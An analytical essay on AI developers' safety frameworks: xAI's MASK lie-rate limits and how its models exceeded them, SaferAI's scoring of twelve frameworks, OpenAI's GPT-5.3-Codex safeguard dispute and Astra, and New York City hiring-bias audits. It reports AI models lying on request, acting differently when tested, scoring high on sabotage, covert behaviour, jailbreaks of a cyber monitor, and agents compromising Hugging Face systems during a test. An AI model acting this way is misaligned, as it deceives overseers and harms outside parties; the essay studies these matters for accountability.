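|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Yes |
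| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Yes |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% (modified MASK) | Yes |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20, multiple agents | Not tested | Unknown |
| Summer 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% (MASK-Rectified) | No limit in force |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% (MASK-Rectified) | No limit in force |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, so the company presumably knew about the 43% when it published the limit. This doesn't prove that xAI fitted the limit to the result. But a limit of 40% would have failed every model in the table before April 2026.

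The first breach came six days later. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) said that a rate of 71.9% was not a serious concern because the model was designed for coding and was not expected to be widely used as a general assistant. Yet the same card says xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the framework had no exemption for coding models. The post also questioned what account of loss of control would leave out agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs programs with little supervision. The objection is fair, since such a model has more ways to cause trouble than a chatbot. A better argument would have been that Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 in every category of dangerous capability xAI measured, though xAI had not made the limit depend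 on capability.

Grok 4 Fast passed or failed depending on its mode. On these figures, if more than about 19% of questions went to the mode without reasoning, the combined rate would exceed 50%. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) also reports that a short instruction to answer truthfully cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. Because adding a few sentences can halve the rate, the result depends heavily on which prompt the tester uses. The prompt xAI deployed contained no such instruction, although the company had said in its framework a month earlier that it directly instructs its models not to deceive.

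Grok 4.1's lie rate was 49% with reasoning, just under the 50% limit. If the 1,000 questions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the test could not establish that the true rate was below 50%. The framework did not specify how confident xAI had to be that it was. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing the lie rate, but both of the model's rates were higher than Grok 4's.

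xAI changed the metric for Grok 4.20. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but does not describe the modifications. For comparison, it gives Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as on the original test. Either the modifications did not affect Grok 4's score, or xAI compared results from two different tests. xAI did not test the multi-agent version because MASK's prompts interfere with the agents' instructions. That is a reasonable technical explanation, but one of the model's two modes had no score while the limit was still in force.

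With Grok 4.5, xAI moved to what it calls MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change has some merit, because many MASK prompts give the model a part to play, and an actor who speaks a false line is not lying. But someone has to decide when role-play is obvious, and without scores for the same model under both rules, nobody can tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from better behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* calls the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

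xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) puts the next model's rate at 1.90%, nearly three times as high. xAI corrected its MASK results five days after the date of the original card. Under the August 2025 framework neither figure would have come near the limit, which suggests that a limit of 50% would have had little use under the new grading.

### The limit on restricted queries

It is harder to tell whether any model met the other limit, 1 in 20. The LessWrong post criticized xAI for not reporting whether it met this criterion. The closest figures published in 2025 are for Grok 4.1's input filter, which is meant to block questions about chemical and biological weapons before they reach the model. xAI found that the filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When testers added prompt injections, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry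 ones.

These figures measure what the filter lets through, and the model may still refuse some of those questions. If they were answer rates, the system would pass on plain questions and fail under attack, and the framework did not specify which kind of question counted. In later tests of the whole system with all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology queries and 96.7% of chemistry ones, which would have been well within the limit. Grok 4.6 refused all of them.

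All these results come from xAI's internal test sets, which outsiders cannot rerun to check for errors. xAI made an error in another test, its general refusal test, which contains harmful requests in six languages. Three model cards from August and September 2025 reported that models answered 0% of these requests, but in November xAI disclosed that it had been running only the English ones. On the full set, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. xAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but readers could hardly have discovered the mistake from the earlier percentages alone.

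### Whether MASK measures loss of control

The AI Lab Watch newsletter's repost of the LessWrong piece says that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning disasters caused by AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI had not replied and that nobody had told the author they disagreed.

The main problem with MASK is that its prompts give the model a reason to mislead somebody, so it tests whether a model will deceive people on request. Loss of control would more likely involve a model that deceives its own developers to avoid correction. Such a model might answer every MASK question truthfully, especially if it recognised the test. xAI acknowledged in its framework that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

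Honesty still matters, because people who supervise an AI system rely partly on its own reports, and these are worth less if the model readily contradicts what it believes. A high MASK rate is therefore a bad sign, but a low one is only weak evidence of safety. "Almost nothing" may be slightly too strong, but the criticism holds for a test that was the framework's only numerical limit on loss of control.

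The choice of 50% is even harder to defend. xAI said that deception "hypothetically might exacerbate" the risk, but did not link any rate of lying to a probability or severity of harm. The framework does not explain why a model that lies on almost half of questions is safe enough to release, or why the limit should be 50% rather than some other rate.

### Numbers and words

The MASK limit had faults, but it let outsiders see that xAI had exceeded it. Researchers outside the company created the test, and xAI published its formula and results, so anyone could compare the 71.9% figure with the 50% limit. People with access to a model could also run the public questions themselves.

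Most developers define their capability thresholds in words rather than numbers, as OpenAI does with its capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) reported sharpening the definitions of its critical capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance, and in April 2026 it added a set of "tracked" levels in certain domains. Someone who suspects that a model has crossed a threshold defined in words must first argue about what the words mean.

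Unquantified thresholds let experts consider evidence that no existing benchmark covers, and a developer cannot pass them simply by adding a sentence to a prompt. xAI's June 2026 framework provides for expert testing and for weighing how reliable each evaluation is, so it could lead to better decisions than the old numerical limits, which did not stop xAI from releasing models that exceeded them. But it is now much harder for an outsider to show that xAI has broken its own rule.

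The law may also discourage precise promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says that under Senate Bill 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A missed numerical limit would be easier to prove than a poor judgement. There is no evidence that xAI dropped its limits for this reason, and the June text draws heavily on the European code of practice, but other companies will face the same incentive.

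### Scoring twelve frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a broader comparison of what developers promise. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores so that companies and readers could dispute them.

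Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere bottom with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best framework on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 0% and 60%. Their averages are 40% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice each time would score 70%. For the twelve real frameworks, the equivalent figure is 54%:

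| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Developers could triple the median score without inventing any new practices, but still fall well short of the standard. The shortfall is greatest in risk analysis, where every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. xAI's numerical pass marks would not have helped much on this criterion, because it requires a probability and severity of harm rather than a benchmark score.

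Governance has the widest gap between the median and the best combined practice. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a role in detail. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis may need methods that nobody has yet developed. If so, a lack of scientific knowledge hardly justifies having no internal audit.

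The researchers acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that the scoring involved subjective judgement, and that what a company writes may not match what it does. A company may do more than it promises, or it may publish a limit and release a model that exceeds it, as xAI did. The researchers also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

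Like the developers, SaferAI had to choose its own parameters. Its criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. The 54% is close to a simple average of the four areas. It would be about 61% if governance counted for half the total and the other areas shared the rest equally, or about 49% if risk analysis counted for half. Neither change would make the typical framework look strong.

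### A test from outside the companies

SaferAI scored documents, but outsiders can also test the models themselves, as the security firm Gray Swan did in its prompt injection benchmark. An outside firm could, for example, measure how often AI agents from different developers cheat on the same 25 scenarios.

A model could do well on MASK and badly on such a test, since the two measure different behaviour. Cheating on a task also seems closer to loss of control than lying on request does, because the agent breaks the rules without being asked.

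Using the same test for every developer would make comparison easier, but the firm would still have to choose the scenarios and decide what counts as cheating. If the test ran each of 25 scenarios the same number of times, a model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the rest would score 8%, and so would one that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. The two models might need quite different safeguards. Setting a pass mark would also require judgement, since both models would pass at 10% and fail at 5%.

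If the firm also sold security services to AI developers, it might profit from alarming results that create demand for those services, or from staying on good terms with the companies it ranks. Even so, no developer could choose a more favourable denominator after seeing its score.

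## OpenAI's tracked risks and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI defines its thresholds mostly in words, and in February 2026 a watchdog group accused it of breaking one of its rules. OpenAI and the group disagreed over whether a safeguard applied to every model with a certain level of hacking ability, or only to those that could also work for long periods without human direction. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on what a sentence in its framework means. A few years earlier, such a disagreement would mainly have affected OpenAI's reputation.

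### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. OpenAI focuses most on "tracked categories" of risk, for which it tests each covered model and prepares safeguards in advance.

OpenAI makes a capability a tracked category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the capability to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability with tests. The harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe, for example by killing thousands of people. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

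OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five others are "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet subject to the same rules. They include sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on tests, and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

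The criteria help OpenAI concentrate on a few extreme risks, but because they require a risk to be measurable, a serious risk can stay off the main list if nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI put long-range autonomy among the research categories because its threat models were not yet mature. Ten months later, the lack of a good test for long-range autonomy became central to the dispute.

### What High and Critical require

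Each tracked category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while one at Critical could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with 2021 tools | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
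| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and executes novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

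The last row shows that two developers can set different thresholds for similar risks. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of progress, whereas one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical is a fivefold increase. The baselines also differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's test appears much harder to meet.

All High models need stronger security controls. Models rated High for biological, chemical or cyber risks also need safeguards against misuse before outside release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI had not worked out what those should be when it wrote the framework, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified them.

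OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves much to judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that testers looking for ways past the model's cyber monitor found six complete universal jailbreaks, methods that work consistently across different harmful requests. In about ten hours, the UK's AI Security Institute developed another, which succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it could detect and ban users who got through. That may be right, but the framework sets no limit on how many jailbreaks are acceptable.

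The people who make these judgements work for OpenAI. The company's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### What the 2025 version changed

Under the first version's simpler rules, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below. The 2025 version drops the low and medium levels and replaces the score after safeguards with an assessment of the safeguards themselves. OpenAI called its earlier method of rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place "flawed". There is a good case for the change, because a model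 that refuses to answer during a capability test may still answer a determined attacker. But the new approach is harder for outsiders to check, as was xAI's policy after it dropped its numerical limits.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would keep addressing them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

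This reasoning is more convincing for ordinary propaganda than for the dangers the old thresholds described. Propaganda often works gradually, and other people can answer it, so its harm may not be immediate or irremediable. But *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on LessWrong, compares the old High level to the skill of someone who could change a whole country, and argues that society could not be expected to cope with the Critical level. A model that persuasive might well meet all five criteria. Because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, its framework has no threshold at which greater persuasive ability would trigger new safeguards.

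### Risk relative to competitors

The 2025 version also added that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

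The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, here a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors' in this way.

| Developer | How competitors' models could matter, as of October 2025 |
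|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust safeguards under the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | Could adjust security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security |
| Meta | Counts a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers how much a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
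| Amazon | Considers how much a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and some of the others may have changed too. Under the first three, a competitor's release could weaken the safeguards on a model. Meta's rule could take effect earlier, because a model might never reach the critical threshold if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible.

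The argument for these clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if attackers can already get the same dangerous capability from another model. The safeguards still cost money, delay releases and block some legitimate work.

The argument depends on how many people would switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each receive 100,000 dangerous requests a year. One blocks 95% of them and the other 60%, so together they answer 45,000. If the more careful company lowers its block rate to 61%, it is still more protective than its competitor, but the total rises to 79,000. Risk stays about the same only if the people who got the extra 34,000 answers would otherwise have got equally useful help from the competitor.

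Williams and colleagues doubt that this will usually be true. Attackers may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it hard to use, and two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful medical advice, because the number of people harmed is likely to rise with the number of users exposed. If one poorly controlled model had a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second with the same independent risk would raise the total to about 2%.

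A company would also have trouble confirming that the conditions hold. Developers often find it hard to assess their own models, and they know less about a competitor's models and private safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may be too ready to conclude that its own protections are better.

Even if every assessment is accurate, the least careful developer can set the standard for the others. In the example, OpenAI's clause would allow a block rate just above 60%, provided overall risk did not meaningfully increase. If the competitor blocked only 20% of requests, the minimum would be just above 20%. The competitor would lower OpenAI's minimum without agreeing to OpenAI's framework or even knowing about the change. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

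OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment is a useful protection because it would let outsiders challenge the comparison. But a separate part of the framework lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and that part does not repeat the requirement for a public announcement. A competitor's weak safeguards could therefore affect a release decision even if OpenAI never formally used the adjustment clause.

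### Laws that enforce the company's own standard

Under California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, developers of the most computationally demanding models must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must include the thresholds they use, and they must not make misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

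The law defines a catastrophe, but it leaves the thresholds and most details of the safeguards to the developer. Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which made the complaint against OpenAI. He described the obligation as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with communicating honestly about the plan and not violating it. A developer can also change its plan to remove a rule it finds inconvenient. Outsiders still gain from the law, because a company that breaks a published promise may now have to defend itself to a public authority.

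Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. The bill legislators passed that June would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped that prohibition and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

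New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter than California's in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But the abandoned prohibition would have mattered more, because it would have let the state judge a release by a standard the developer had not written.

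### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule this out because the model had met the required score on each of three tests.

One test used professional-level hacking puzzles. Another measured how consistently the model could find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference was about three of 102 attempts. In the third test, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for its predecessor. An attack counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

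These choices made a High rating easier to reach, so OpenAI was not using lenient tests to stay below its own threshold. The disagreement was about what the rating required OpenAI to do next.

### Two readings of the same rule

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

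The framework requires strong safeguards against misalignment, described in an appendix, for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cybersecurity capability. This requirement concerns use inside OpenAI rather than sale to customers. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI was already running a large system to monitor its staff's use of its coding agents, so the condition was probably met.

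The instruction does not mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which lists the risks the safeguards address, includes the risk that a model could bypass OpenAI's internal controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

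OpenAI's reading has some support. The framework calls these measures "risk-specific", so it makes sense to match each safeguard with the risk beside it. In a separate table on research categories, the row for long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities. This could mean that both long-range autonomy and High capabilities are necessary.

However, the appendix that the rule cites suggests that the rule covers every High cyber model, not only those with long-range autonomy. The appendix lists several claims a developer could establish to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. There would be little reason to let OpenAI satisfy the rule by showing that a model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous if the rule already excluded models without long-range autonomy.

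At least one outsider had read the framework similarly before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 version, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This is weak evidence, because the author was summarising the document and had no particular reason to consider OpenAI's later interpretation.

On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. But OpenAI did not necessarily break the rule, because it could still have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the necessary autonomy. The readings differ partly in who bears the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed good evidence that the model was not autonomous or that some other safeguard was adequate, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it needed to act only if the model was autonomous.

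### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities", a conclusion it based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. But it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove its claim, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

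The other evidence was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI thought the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security firm, tested it on multi-stage cyber operations. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up despite instructions not to.

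OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that rating, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, because a model can reach High by automating a whole cyber operation, and OpenAI said it could not rule that out either. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, both readings would have required the safeguards.

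OpenAI could not easily have relied on its other protections either. It monitored staff use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low but non-zero rates of covert behaviour. That is mildly reassuring about how the model tends to behave, but Apollo also found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

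OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card on the day of release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity beforehand. The complaint is reasonable even if OpenAI had always intended the narrower meaning, because OpenAI explained the rule only after testing the model.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An enforcement case would have to settle whether a developer's account of what it meant can override the more natural reading of what it published. If it can, vague wording would protect a company from being held to its commitments.

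### A separate framework for legal purposes

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company describes as its framework under the California law. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the EU's code of practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that went beyond legal requirements.

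A separate framework for California is useful because the state's law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm. But it may also narrow what the state can enforce, because OpenAI could argue that breaking a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework does not violate the California framework. The ban on misleading statements might still apply, depending on what OpenAI had said about its compliance.

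### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached its framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but allowed other work to continue.

Whether this followed the framework again depends on how one treats uncertainty. In February, OpenAI had applied the safeguards for High because it could not rule out High. If the same principle applied to Critical, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the duty to halt began only with a firm finding that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's partial pause went further than the framework required.

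OpenAI had another reason for caution by then. Its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. The incident showed that models could cause harm during internal work, though it did not involve Astra and does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had been dangerous six months earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training and much wider monitoring. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

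OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, whose wording had not changed since April 2025. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. The announcement also set out what safeguards for a Critical model had to cover and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release.

OpenAI could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then and so no longer had to halt development. It had also described many of the security controls in August, and the delays were a real setback. But outsiders had little chance to examine the standard before OpenAI announced that Astra had met it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release two days later.

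## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI wrote the tests they applied to their own models. Employers in New York City have less freedom when they use software to screen job applicants. Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to test the software for bias every year, using a calculation the city specifies, and requires the employer to publish a summary of the results. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software.

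New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an audit to test hiring software for disparate impact, which occurs when a tool's results favour some groups over others, whatever its makers intended. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but need not cover age or disability. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

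### The impact ratio

The city's metric is the impact ratio. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and the ratio for men is 1. The auditor does the same for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination of these with sex.

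The city sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, complies with this law as long as it publishes the figure. Lawyers and employers still tend to compare the ratio with 0.8, because of the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact). In the example, the tool would have to advance 32% of women to reach that level. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer may be able to justify a lower ratio, and a higher one does not rule out discrimination.

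The formula also misses some differences. If a tool advances 99% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.91, even though women are ten times as likely to fail.

For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But the employer may interview only the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 12 men and 8 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.67.

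### How the choice of data changes the ratio

The city left more room for choice over the data than over the formula. In this invented example, an employer's tool has selected 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men:

| Data in the audit | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Do the rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own records | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Pooled with an employer that selected 40% of both | 70 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0.88 | Yes, if the first employer contributes its records |
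| Own records, but ten rejected women did not state their sex | 30 of 90 | 40 of 100 | 0.83 | Yes, if the summary gives the number of unknowns |
| Test data with equal selection rates | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.00 | Only if there is too little historical data |

Pooling data across employers is useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio. But employers set different cut-off scores for the same tool, so a pooled ratio may not describe any of them. It can also show a disparity that no employer has. Suppose one employer has 80 male and 20 female applicants and selects half of each group, while another has 20 male and 80 female applicants and selects a tenth of each group. Each employer's ratio is 1, but the pooled ratio is 0.43.

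In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The researchers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from HireVue, a hiring software company, and the reports seemed to include results from the same analyses.

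Test data is any data other than records of the tool's real use. An employer may use it only if it lacks enough historical data. The summary must describe how the auditor obtained the test data, but the rules do not require the data to resemble real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data, and that some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so if the groups are large, the ratios will usually be close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people.

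An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In an example in the city's rules, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They account for only 17 of 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio, and the lowest one remaining would be 0.806. There is a statistical case for this, because the tool selected seven of the 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Readers can still calculate the omitted ratio, because the summary must give the group's selection rate.

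Leaving out a small group can raise every other group's ratio if the small group had the highest selection rate. Suppose the tool selects 50% of a small group and 40% and 36% of two large ones. The lowest ratio is 36 ÷ 50, or 0.72, if the small group is included, and 36 ÷ 40, or 0.90, if it is left out. Auditors evidently disagree about which groups to include. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits, which is impossible if the denominator is the highest selection rate.

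*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law also lets auditors exclude historical data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion.

Missing information may matter more than any of these choices. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them, though they acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was still 28%.

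### Who decides which tools count

The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence.

If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law applies. If the employer cut the score's weight to 30% and raised the interview's to 40%, the law would probably no longer apply, although the software and any bias in it would be the same. Many employers presumably never write such weights down, which makes it even harder to check whether the law applies to them.

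This part of the definition was disputed from the start. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) found in *Auditing Work* that software vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions. Civil society groups asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept it.

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit reports and notices to candidates, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and counted 18 reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

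The study does not establish that any of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a hiring tool, might have decided that the law did not cover the tool it used, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an unfavourable audit that it preferred not to post. Outsiders cannot treat a missing audit as a violation because they do not know whether the employer needed one. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

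The compliance rate is unknown because there is no count of how many of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used such tools, but only 9% if 200 did. The 18 may also include employers outside the law's scope, because some may have published audits they did not need. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool.

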